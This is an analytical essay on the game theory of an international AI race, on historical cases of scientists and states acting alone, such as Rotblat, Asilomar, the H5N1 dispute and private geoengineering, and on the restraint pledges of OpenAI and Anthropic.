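If two equally matched countries both race, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. If one pauses, the chance falls to 16%, because the country still racing usually wins. It falls to zero only if both pause.

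### Which game the AI race is

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that a state's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out catastrophe because the paper treats domination by a rival as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a later one. A state that pauses alone must therefore lose. The table gives the same result when L is zero.

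*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, models a race in which the result depends on the size of the risk. Two countries choose simultaneously between a baseline programme and a faster one that neglects safety. The model assumes that exactly one of them will get AGI and that both have the same information. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of going faster, they are likely to accelerate. If the risk is larger, cooperation becomes more stable, but they may still race, as in the middle column of the table. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, suggests that adding risks that accumulate over several rounds could also create conditions for cooperation.

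Supporters of an American sprint to superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and concludes that they count against racing. If an AI could defeat any army, a state that lost control of it would be in mortal danger. To give that advantage, the AI would also have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. Rivals who saw it coming would have reason to attack before it was ready. And the few people in charge of a controllable superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

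Katzke and Futerman therefore think the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. They say the race has this structure as long as the dangers are not negligible. This holds for a state that wants only to survive, because winning gives it nothing that mutual restraint wouldn't. But a state that wants supremacy may accept considerable danger. In the first column of the table, racing alone is the better choice even with a 16% chance of catastrophe.

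### A catastrophe that drops out of the calculation

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gets a much bleaker result by asking what happens once the race is under way. The first player to deploy AGI pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and brings its owner a value V. Otherwise everyone, including the player who waited, loses D. If the winner takes everything, a player compares:

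> Deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
>
> Let the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and the player deploys whenever πV is greater than I. In an invented example, π is 80%, V is 50, D is 200 and I is 10. The expected value is 40 − 40 − 10 = −10 if the player deploys first and −40 if the rival does. So the player deploys, although it expects to be worse off than if nobody deployed. If D were 2,000, the expected values would be −370 and −400, and the player would still deploy.

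Tan calls the range of V in which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 12.5, where deploying first becomes better than coming second, to 62.5, where deployment becomes worthwhile in itself. A larger D raises the upper limit without changing the lower one. For this reason, Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race merely by making everyone more afraid.

But if neither player deployed, both would get zero. Tan's comparison leaves out this option because it takes the rival's acceleration as given. Suppose that, in the payoff table, a racer always beat a country that held back, instead of winning 80% of the time. Against a rival that raced, racing would then be better than restraint by 40 for every value of L. Against a rival that held back, restraint would still be better once L exceeded 150. Tan's result is a warning for a country that is sure its rival won't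 stop, but it isn't evidence that the rival won't.

Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and proposes two ways to change them. The first is for developers to post a large deposit that they forfeit if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice D to make both players wait as long as is best for them jointly. Tan admits that nobody could pay that much if D is the loss from global ruin, though a smaller deposit would still help. The second is to require the winner to share the prize. With the figures above, guaranteeing the loser about 44% of it would have the same effect as the full deposit.

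### What a lead is worth

The two countries have been equal so far. Roussel and colleagues let one be ahead, and measure the cost of catastrophe against the value of a safe win, so that a cost of 1 means the catastrophe is as bad as a win is good. Racing carries a 15% risk. They sort the results into four "worlds". In Preemption both countries race, and in Safe Harmony both pause. In Trust each will pause only if the other does. In Subversion the leader pauses and the country behind takes its chance to overtake. If the winner takes everything and there is moderate uncertainty about who will win, their formulas give these stable outcomes:

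| Cost of catastrophe | Equal countries | Leader with a 73% chance of winning if both race |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 1 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, the other races |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 3 | Both pause | Both pause |

A clear leader can therefore do more good by pausing alone than one of two equal competitors can. Even when it pauses, the leader finishes ahead of a racing rival 56% of the time, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to under 7%. Between equals, a lone pause cuts it only to about 10%. Pausing is in the leader's own interest once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 0.7. Its rival doesn't pause until the harm exceeds about 1.6, because it has less to lose by taking the risk.

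The leader's advantage runs out, though. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader pauses, the follower stops getting new ideas from it and needs about twelve months to catch up instead of six. If the leader pauses for longer than that, it loses its lead. Rules that slow only the leader can lower the leader's own risk but raise the world's, if they let a racing follower catch up just as the technology becomes most dangerous. Gan's inputs come from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, not from measurements.

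Perhaps a developer should race ahead now so that it has enough of a lead to slow down for safety later. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) has a result that seems to support this. In its model, several teams with different capabilities each choose a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its probability of avoiding disaster equals its safety level. When everyone's capability is known, the winner's safety level is its capability lead over the second team divided by the teams' "enmity", up to a maximum of 1. Enmity measures how bad it is for a team when another succeeds, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For a given level of enmity, doubling the lead therefore doubles the winner's safety level, up to that maximum.

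But teams in this model receive their capability by chance and can go faster only by taking fewer precautions, so sprinting would reduce the safety it was meant to increase. A developer could avoid this trade-off by finding a way to go faster that didn't reduce safety and that its rivals couldn't copy.

### When knowing more makes the race worse

Armstrong and colleagues also compared teams that know nothing about anyone's capability with teams that know only their own, and with teams that know everyone's. For maximum enmity, and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

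| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. If there are two teams, each then expects to win half the time, and cutting precautions wouldn't raise that chance enough to justify the extra danger. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take that risk, and a leader that sees a close rival behind it has to cut precautions to stay in front. With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it has less reason to worry about a danger it would cause only by winning. The risk is therefore high even when no team knows how capable any of them is.

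Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk from 33% to 19% when each knows only its own capability, and from 42% to 23% when each also knows the other's. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging teams, but they admit that hiding capabilities can make trust harder to build. A developer's promise to hold back is also hard to trust when rivals can't see what it is doing.

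### What inspection changes

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. In the prisoner's dilemma, where L is 50, a country that secretly races gets 56 instead of 50. Now suppose inspectors have a chance q of catching it early enough for the other country to resume racing:

> Keep the agreement: 50
>
> Cheat: 56 × (1 − q) + 30 × q = 56 − 26q

Cheating is no longer worthwhile once q exceeds about 23%. Inspection deters cheating here because the other side will respond, but only if it finds out in time.

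In a stag hunt, no country wants to cheat on a partner it trusts, so inspectors mainly have to reassure each country that the other is holding back. When L is 200, a country should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 40% likely to do so. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, that threshold is only about 11%, which is why they say verification can work even if it is far from perfect. But the threshold depends heavily on the stakes, and it rises to about 89% when L is 100, just inside the range that makes the game a stag hunt.

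Katzke and Futerman give an example of the same reasoning when one country suspects another. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds. If inspections lowered its estimate for China to below 10%, it would decide not to build, even though it still had some doubt about China.

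They think such inspections are feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that other states could see. Auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips could provide more evidence. Inspections might stop working if developers learned to spread training over many small sites or needed far less computing power.

Inspections may also reveal more than whether a rival is complying. Katzke and Futerman take this problem from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often exposes secrets an enemy could use. By this argument, ordinary AI is a bad candidate for arms control, since armies and businesses use much the same systems. Katzke and Futerman think a ban limited to superintelligence would be easier to check, because nobody's economy depends on it yet.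 The results of Armstrong and colleagues suggest another reason to limit what inspectors report, since it is safer to confirm that a rival has stopped than to reveal exactly how far it had got.

In Gan's model, an agreement to pause lasts only as long as monitoring costs each country less than it gains from the pause. Computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a country that cheats can make the same progress in less time each year. A follower that would need twelve months to catch the paused leader at the start would need less than six after two years. Monitoring has to become more intensive as the time to respond shrinks, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth, whereas the plan that prompted the paper calls for a five-year pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible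 from the start.

A treaty that also stopped the world's stock of AI chips from growing would slow this decline. Gan finds that a verified commitment by both sides to do more safety research during the pause also helps, extending the agreement to about 25 months. Even with good monitoring, a race remains an equilibrium, so the countries still have to choose the agreement.

Tan worries that inspections could make the final stage of a race more dangerous. Early on, reliable inspections can show a developer that its rival is years from deployment, which lets it take its time. Later, they may show that the rival is nearly finished, and a developer about to lose everything may deploy an unsafe system first. Tan therefore wants any inspection scheme to include a share of the prize for whoever comes second.

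### Selfish racers and well-meaning ones

Two selfish countries can race even when they agree about every fact, if they want to win strongly enough. More research into the dangers helps if it persuades them that L is larger than they thought, but if they already know L is 50, they will race anyway. Shared prizes, penalties and inspections can change their incentives.

Actors who pursue the common good don't care who gets the benefits. In the payoff table, a safe win is worth 100 to the world whichever country achieves it, so neither country has reason to go first if it thinks the other is equally careful. The same is true in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team with no enmity gains nothing by beating an equally safe rival.

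Well-meaning actors start racing when they disagree about who is more careful. Tan calls this the "saviour's trap". If a developer believes its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, the value it places on deploying first rises by D times the difference in probability. A difference of ten percentage points adds 20 when D is 200, and 200 when D is 2,000. A larger potential catastrophe therefore makes the developer hurry more, although it made no difference to equally careful selfish players. Two developers can each be sure they are the safer one, as in the 15% and 30% example, but at least one must be wrong.

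This failure is closer to the unilateralist's curse than to a prisoner's dilemma, and it needs a different remedy. An independent comparison of the developers' safety work might settle which of them is safer, provided both accepted the result, but counting their chips wouldn't. Pooling evidence should help people who share an aim, but selfish rivals may use it to work out how many precautions they can drop.

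Most real developers probably want both to prevent a catastrophe and to make a profit, and their rivals will see them racing whatever their motives. Relying on a remedy designed only for well-meaning actors is therefore risky.

### Different beliefs and more players

Most of these models assume that the players agree about the danger. Suppose instead that one country thinks L is 200 and the other thinks it is 50. The less worried country races whatever its rival does. The more worried country would hold back if its rival did, but if it knows its rival will race, it races too, because racing gives it 0 and holding back alone gives it −12. If it thought L was 1,000, it would hold back alone and accept the remaining danger. In either case, the less worried country prevents joint restraint. Persuading that country may do more good than any further caution by the more worried one.

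Roussel and colleagues think that fear of losing control is growing, and that a moratorium may be closer to being in each state's interest than people assume. Their evidence includes open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. This evidence shows concern, but not how a government would weigh a catastrophe against supremacy. Two of the team belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that President Trump was still declaring in 2026 that whoever wins AI, wins.

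Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is yet committed to racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could prompt China to race by racing itself. They advise the United States to improve safety on its own and together with others. Gan's warning about unilateral slowdowns applies to a leader whose follower is already racing, so it conflicts with their advice only if China is already racing.

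More players make joint restraint harder, for the same reason they worsen the unilateralist's curse. If ten developers each independently have a 95% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them do is only about 60%. Roussel and colleagues expect extra players to leave less room for a moratorium, and point out that governments also have to win elections. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries direct their companies' choices, though they acknowledge that states, firms and researchers are in several overlapping races. If governments can't control their own companies, an agreement between the United States and China might fail even though both intend to keep it.

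## What past decisions by scientists, inventors and states show

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had to choose without the numbers that models of a race assign to every outcome. Early in 1939, in Warsaw, he found that uranium atoms release more neutrons when they split than it takes to split them, and realized that a chain reaction might produce an enormously powerful bomb. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he vowed to tell nobody. He also assumed, correctly, that physicists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, so any of them could start a bomb project by speaking up.

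### Physicists and the atomic bomb

In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, Rotblat recalled fearing that Germany would build a bomb and, over months of agonizing, persuading himself that Britain needed its own to deter Hitler from using one. In August 1939 he showed his calculations to his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, who saw nothing wrong with them. Wertenstein said he wouldn't do such work himself but refused to tell Rotblat what to do. Germany invaded Poland days later. Once Poland had fallen, Rotblat took his plan to James Chadwick, who ran the physics department at Liverpool, where Rotblat was by then working.

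Britain would probably have started its bomb project at about the same time if Rotblat had kept quiet. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, independently had the same idea, and their memorandum of March 1940 led the government to set up a committee on the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues nevertheless write that Rotblat "unilaterally triggered" the British project, and he also believed that he had started the work in England. Rotblat was also wrong about the danger of a German bomb, since Germany never came close to building one. Many of his colleagues shared his fear and had little more evidence than he did, so consulting more of them might not have corrected the mistake.

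Physicists tried to agree to keep their uranium research secret. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked Frédéric Joliot in Paris not to publish research on the neutrons that uranium releases. Joliot's team published its results in March and April, and Szilard's American colleagues then saw little point in withholding theirs. That April, the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck told the German military that uranium might yield an explosive far stronger than any in use. American scientists began withholding their uranium papers in 1940. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the papers had stopped appearing, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

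Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, at Los Alamos in early 1944. That March he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late in the year Chadwick told him that intelligence reports indicated the Germans were not working on a bomb. (Rotblat remembered this as October, while OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US government history, dates it to November.) Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

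In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat gives the reasons he heard from scientists who were troubled but stayed. The most common reason was that they wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, his biographer Brown (2025) considers Rotblat's own departure far more complicated than his later account of it, though "no less noble". Chadwick, for example, saw clear advantages for British physics in having Rotblat back.

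Rotblat's departure didn't stop the bomb. It might have led others to reconsider, but security officers forbade him to explain why he left, so his colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Refusing to take part imposes very little on other people, but it doesn't achieve much unless they know the reason.

Szilard stayed in the project and tried to persuade the president. In the first version of his petition, reproduced in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, he asked the president to rule out any use of atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. Fifty-nine people at the project's Chicago laboratory signed it. To win wider support, he rewrote it to allow the bomb's use if the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. He and 69 others signed the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945),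 on 17 July.

The signatories of the *Szilard Petition* sent it through official channels. According to the Nuclear Museum's introduction to the petition, neither the president nor the secretary of war saw it before the United States bombed Hiroshima. The signatories had respected Truman's right to decide, but officials kept the petition from reaching him in time. He might well have ignored it, but someone considering a leak can fairly point to this case.

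### The hydrogen bomb in a magazine

By the late 1970s a handful of governments knew how to build a hydrogen bomb, and each kept the design secret. The editors of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought this secrecy let a small elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Their reporter, Howard Morland, worked out the mechanism from interviews and unclassified sources. The editors accepted that publishing it might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa, but judged that weakening nuclear secrecy mattered more.

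The US Department of Energy offered to help a magazine rewrite an article without its secret parts. The editors refused, and in March 1979 a federal judge blocked publication. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter in which an amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, described much the same design as the article did. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article that November. The court had restrained only one of the people able to disclose the secret.

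Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge the result of publishing the article. South Africa has since dismantled its nuclear weapons, and Pakistan has never tested a hydrogen bomb. India announced in 1998 that it had tested one, though some experts doubt it worked properly. Outsiders can't tell whether the article helped any weapons designer. The benefits are equally hard to identify, because the large movement against nuclear weapons in the early 1980s had many other causes.

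### Biologists who agreed to stop

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine DNA from a monkey virus with DNA from bacteria that live in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object because the virus could cause tumours in animals. Berg asked other colleagues what they thought and postponed the experiment.

By 1974 many laboratories could recombine DNA. That July, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until an international conference could assess the risks. They could not enforce this, yet researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They replaced the moratorium with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments and ruled out a few. The following year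 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants.

The moratorium had several advantages that a halt to AI development would lack. It covered only a few kinds of experiment and lasted about seven months. The people who asked for it were among those best able to do the experiments. Most laboratories depended on public money, and no company yet stood to lose large sums by waiting.

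Some participants later thought they had overreacted. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, came to regret signing it. The disasters the scientists feared never happened, and regulators later relaxed many of the rules. This may mean that the precautions worked, or that the danger was small all along.

Other critics objected that scientists had regulated themselves. The Asilomar organizers left biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, and people who lived near the laboratories had no vote. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied them. The panel recommended letting the work continue with extra safeguards, and the research resumed after a delay of months.

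### The dispute over bird flu

Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They believed the results would help governments recognize dangerous strains in nature. In December 2011 an American biosecurity board recommended that they publish their general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

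In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. They extended it to a year, and it appears to have held. But the attempt to keep the details secret failed. In February a World Health Organization meeting, made up largely of flu specialists, favoured full publication. The American board then considered revised papers and reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's but only twelve to six to publish Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within months, after Fouchier had applied under protest for a Dutch export licence.

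The teams had therefore consulted widely, and official bodies had approved the result. But much of this happened after the viruses existed, when the only choice left was whether to publish, and many of those consulted worked in the same field. Armstrong complains that the reviewers had "closely aligned priorities", so they would probably share the researchers' blind spots. Neither virus is known to have caused an outbreak, but that is weak evidence that the research was worth a small chance of a pandemic. The American government paused funding for some of this research in 2014, resumed it under a new review process in 2017, and ordered another pause in 2025.

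### Horsepox and the edited twins

David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, led a team that synthesized horsepox, a relative of smallpox that seems to have died out in nature. Horsepox isn't a danger to people, and Evans's commercial partner hoped to use it to make a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics said that safer vaccines already existed and that the work would make it easier to recreate smallpox. Evans thought scientists already knew that smallpox could be recreated, and he wanted governments to take that possibility seriously.

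He had informed Canadian authorities, and in 2016 he described the work to a World Health Organization committee. But no institution had a clear duty to decide whether the benefits justified the risk to the rest of the world. Two journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in 2018, after reviewers there had also considered its potential for misuse. When any of several journals can publish a paper, it can appear even if the editors of all but one think it too dangerous.

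At a summit in 2015, leading scientists declared it irresponsible to create gene-edited babies before the technique was safe and there was broad social agreement. He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, ignored this restriction. In November 2018, he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. He said he was proud of the work and thought it would help families affected by the virus.

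He Jiankui had told several American scientists about his plans to create gene-edited babies. At least one objected strongly, but none raised a public alarm. A Chinese court later found that he had forged ethical review documents and sentenced him to three years in prison. His edits didn't match the natural mutation known to protect against HIV, and doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection. A third edited child was born in 2019. The effects on the children's health are still unclear, and the children may pass the changes on to their own offspring.

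Almost all scientists condemned him, and China tightened its laws. The norm had failed to prevent the experiment, but it made the condemnation quicker and the punishment easier to defend. It might have done more if the scientists he confided in had been expected to report him. Wertenstein had similarly left the decision to Rotblat's conscience. Of these confidants, only Pollack stopped an experiment, and the scientist he spoke to was willing to listen.

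### Austin's rabbits

Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England in 1859. He is supposed to have said that they "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home". They multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues consider this a clearer example of harmful unilateral action than Rotblat's case or the magazine's, because many others could have brought in rabbits and had not.

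Austin had some evidence for his optimism, because settlers had been bringing rabbits to Australia since 1788 and these had not overrun the continent. His neighbours might well have agreed with him, since settlers in Victoria soon founded a society to import useful and attractive animals. In 2022 the geneticist Joel Alves and colleagues traced the invasion mainly to Austin's shipment, which included wild rabbits that were probably better suited to the country than the earlier, tamer ones.

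Official approval does not guarantee a good outcome either. In 1935 a government bureau in Queensland released cane toads to eat the beetles that damaged sugar cane. The entomologist Walter Froggatt warned that the toads might become a pest, and the national government briefly banned further releases, then lifted the ban under pressure. The toads did little to control the beetles, and they still poison native animals that try to eat them.

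In 1997 New Zealand's government refused to import a virus that kills rabbits, which were a pest there. Within weeks the virus was in the country anyway, almost certainly because farmers had smuggled it in. Its arrival made the refusal pointless, and the government soon made the virus legal to use, though the farmers hadn't persuaded anyone to reverse the decision.

### Private attempts to cool the planet

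Make Sunsets, a small American company, has begun releasing sulphur into the stratosphere, although nobody has done what the twentieth state did. Luke Iseman and Andrew Song founded the company in 2022, and Iseman launched the first balloons in Mexico without asking the government. He has said he thinks it would be wrong not to act. The company sells "cooling credits" based on its own estimate of how much the particles cool the Earth.

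Make Sunsets has had a negligible direct effect on the climate. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Government Action* reports that the company had released about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide by May 2025. Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption released about 15 million tons and cooled the planet by roughly half a degree. The precedent matters more, because the company wants to grow and nobody has clearly established who may stop it.

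Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would ban solar geoengineering experiments. The US Congress has passed no law specifically on the practice, though anyone planning a release must notify the government ten days beforehand. Florida and Tennessee have banned it. In April 2025, the EPA demanded information from the company Make Sunsets and began looking into whether the agency had the authority to intervene. EPA head Lee Zeldin told reporters that the larger a release was, the more clearly it might violate the Clean Air Act, according to The Lion's *‘Terrible idea’*. As of 2 December 2026, Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) had found no federal order closing the company, which reported $527,318 in cash, enough for about 13 months.

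Stardust, an American-Israeli company, had raised $75 million by September 2026, according to Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, and wants governments as its customers. If it sells only to governments, it won't decide alone to cool the planet, but it will have an interest in persuading them to do it. It planned outdoor tests for as early as April 2026. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reports that Douglas MacMartin, a Cornell researcher, thought the company was moving much too fast. Critics also complained that it had not disclosed what its particles were made of.

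Governments have mostly opposed deploying geoengineering while allowing research into it. The parties to the UN's biodiversity convention have had a de facto moratorium on large-scale geoengineering since 2010, but it isn't binding and allows small experiments. In April 2026 the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment to reinforce the 2010 one. Church (2026), in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire*, welcomes the Council's call but wants a permanent ban on use, which some African ministers and Pacific island states support. Britain also opposes deployment but is funding five small outdoor experiments, according to POST's parliamentary briefing *Governance of solar radiation modification research*. The briefing puts worldwide research funding from 2007 to 2025 at about $340 million, half of it from public sources.

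The moratorium has held, but nobody has seriously tried to break it. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) cites a researcher who concluded that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. This supports Armstrong's doubt that one city would do it, but the same doubt does not apply to a powerful state. At a workshop in September 2026, the Ghanaian researcher Portia Adade Williams said that if President Trump decided to reflect sunlight, deployment might be on its way within a week. Hiar's *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (2026) quotes another speaker who feared that populist governments might seize on the technology in a crisis.

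Interest in geoengineering is growing. More than 250 people attended a summit on it in Iceland in October 2026, and Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) found them deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly treat the technology as a source of strategic advantage.

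### Ellsberg and Petrov

The lone actors whom people most admire, such as Daniel Ellsberg, acted quite differently from those who released rabbits. Ellsberg was a military analyst who had worked on the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam. He concluded from it that successive governments had misled the public about the war. Beginning in 1969, he copied it and offered it to members of Congress. He gave it to the *New York Times* only after they didn't make it public, and the newspaper began publishing it in June 1971. He withheld the volumes on diplomatic negotiations to avoid harming peace talks.

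Ellsberg surrendered to the authorities and faced up to 115 years in prison, until a judge dismissed the charges because of government misconduct. The Supreme Court had meanwhile allowed newspapers to continue publishing the Pentagon Papers. He had broken his secrecy obligations, but he left the decision about the war to others. Voters and Congress could read the papers and still support the war, and American troops stayed in Vietnam until 1973. Historians disagree about how much the leak hastened their departure.

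Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre on the night of 26 September 1983, when satellite data indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve many more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. But he later said he had been far from certain. Sunlight reflected off clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

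Petrov decided alone what to report, but assessing warnings was his job, and he gave his superiors his honest judgment. He declined to set off a possible catastrophe, and he didn't take the decision away from anyone, because his superiors could still wait for radar evidence or overrule him. If he had believed the attack was real and hidden it because he thought retaliation was wrong, that would have been unilateral spoiling, though some people might still admire him for it.

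It is unclear how close the world came to war, because Petrov couldn't launch missiles and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. But wrongly confirming a false alarm risked far more than wrongly dismissing five real missiles. A false confirmation might have led the Soviet Union to start a nuclear war, whereas after a strike by five missiles it would still have had thousands of warheads with which to respond.

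### What can be learned from a biased record

We can't infer from these cases how often acting alone turns out well, because people forget so many of the failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 unilateral acts do good and 80 do harm. If historians remember half of the good ones but only one in twenty of the harmful ones, they will know of 10 successes and 4 failures. Acting alone will then seem to work 71% of the time instead of 20%.

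The bias can also run the other way. Most Australians have heard of the rabbits, but few could name an imported animal that caused no trouble. People have no disaster to remember when restraint prevents one, and they rarely blame restraint for the deaths that occur when it delays a cure. It is also impossible to know what would have happened if a decision had been different. If Joliot had agreed not to publish in 1939, another laboratory might have published the same results a month later.

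Any comparison of Ellsberg's success with Austin's failure should also account for the different kinds of action they took. Austin released an organism, Ellsberg disclosed documents, and Rotblat refused to take part when he left Los Alamos. Disclosure is not always milder than release. The Pentagon Papers helped people judge a decision, but a published weapon design lets readers make the weapon. Publishing such a design is closer to releasing an organism because nobody can take it back.

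One pattern holds despite these problems, because it doesn't depend on how many lone actors were right. Others could correct some of their acts but not all of them. Chadwick could find another physicist, Petrov's superiors could overrule him, and Congress could go on funding the war. But Australians could not remove the rabbits, and nobody could restore the twins' original genes. People can usually tell beforehand whether others will be able to correct an act, even when they can't tell whether it will do good. The case for acting alone is therefore much stronger for refusing, or for revealing evidence to those who must decide, than for releasing something that nobody can recall.

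Short voluntary pauses in research can work among people who know one another and depend on the same funders. Biologists twice paused work voluntarily, once for seven months and once for a year, when the work was clearly defined and most of those able to do it agreed to stop. Physicists' first attempt to keep their findings secret failed because one leading laboratory refused, and the ban on gene-edited babies failed because one scientist could hide what he was doing. None of these cases shows that a voluntary pause could last for decades among rivals who expect to profit by breaking it.

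## What AI developers have promised, and what they tell their models about acting alone

The biologists who paused their work gave up little money by waiting. AI developers have promised restraint while competing for enormous profits, so their record is a better test of whether anyone will keep such a promise on their own when it is expensive to do so.

### A promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

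This went further than a promise to slow down, because OpenAI would have quit the race. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams for much the same reason. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later listed the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns among the arrangements meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI, and a company that considers itself the safest developer will never find a rival it ought to assist. There is no public sign that OpenAI ever used the clause, and Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave it out. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring. Sharing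 would limit any one company's power over everyone else, but it would also let more people do something dangerous without anyone else's agreement.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic promised to stop itself. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels according to how dangerous their abilities were, and required stronger safeguards at each level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outstripped its ability to meet those requirements. The pledge depended on Anthropic's own safeguards and hardly at all on its rivals. (From 2024, the policy did reserve a right to lower the requirements if a rival had passed the same threshold without equivalent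 safeguards.)

Anthropic (2026) dropped the pledge from version 3.0 of the policy, released in February 2026. Its reason resembles the argument for joining a race. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular reports on risk with some external review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The company would hold back alone only while it had a significant lead. This fits the finding by Roussel and colleagues that a clear leader can do more good by pausing alone than one of two equal competitors can. But that condition may seldom be met if Bostrom is right that any lead is a matter of months.

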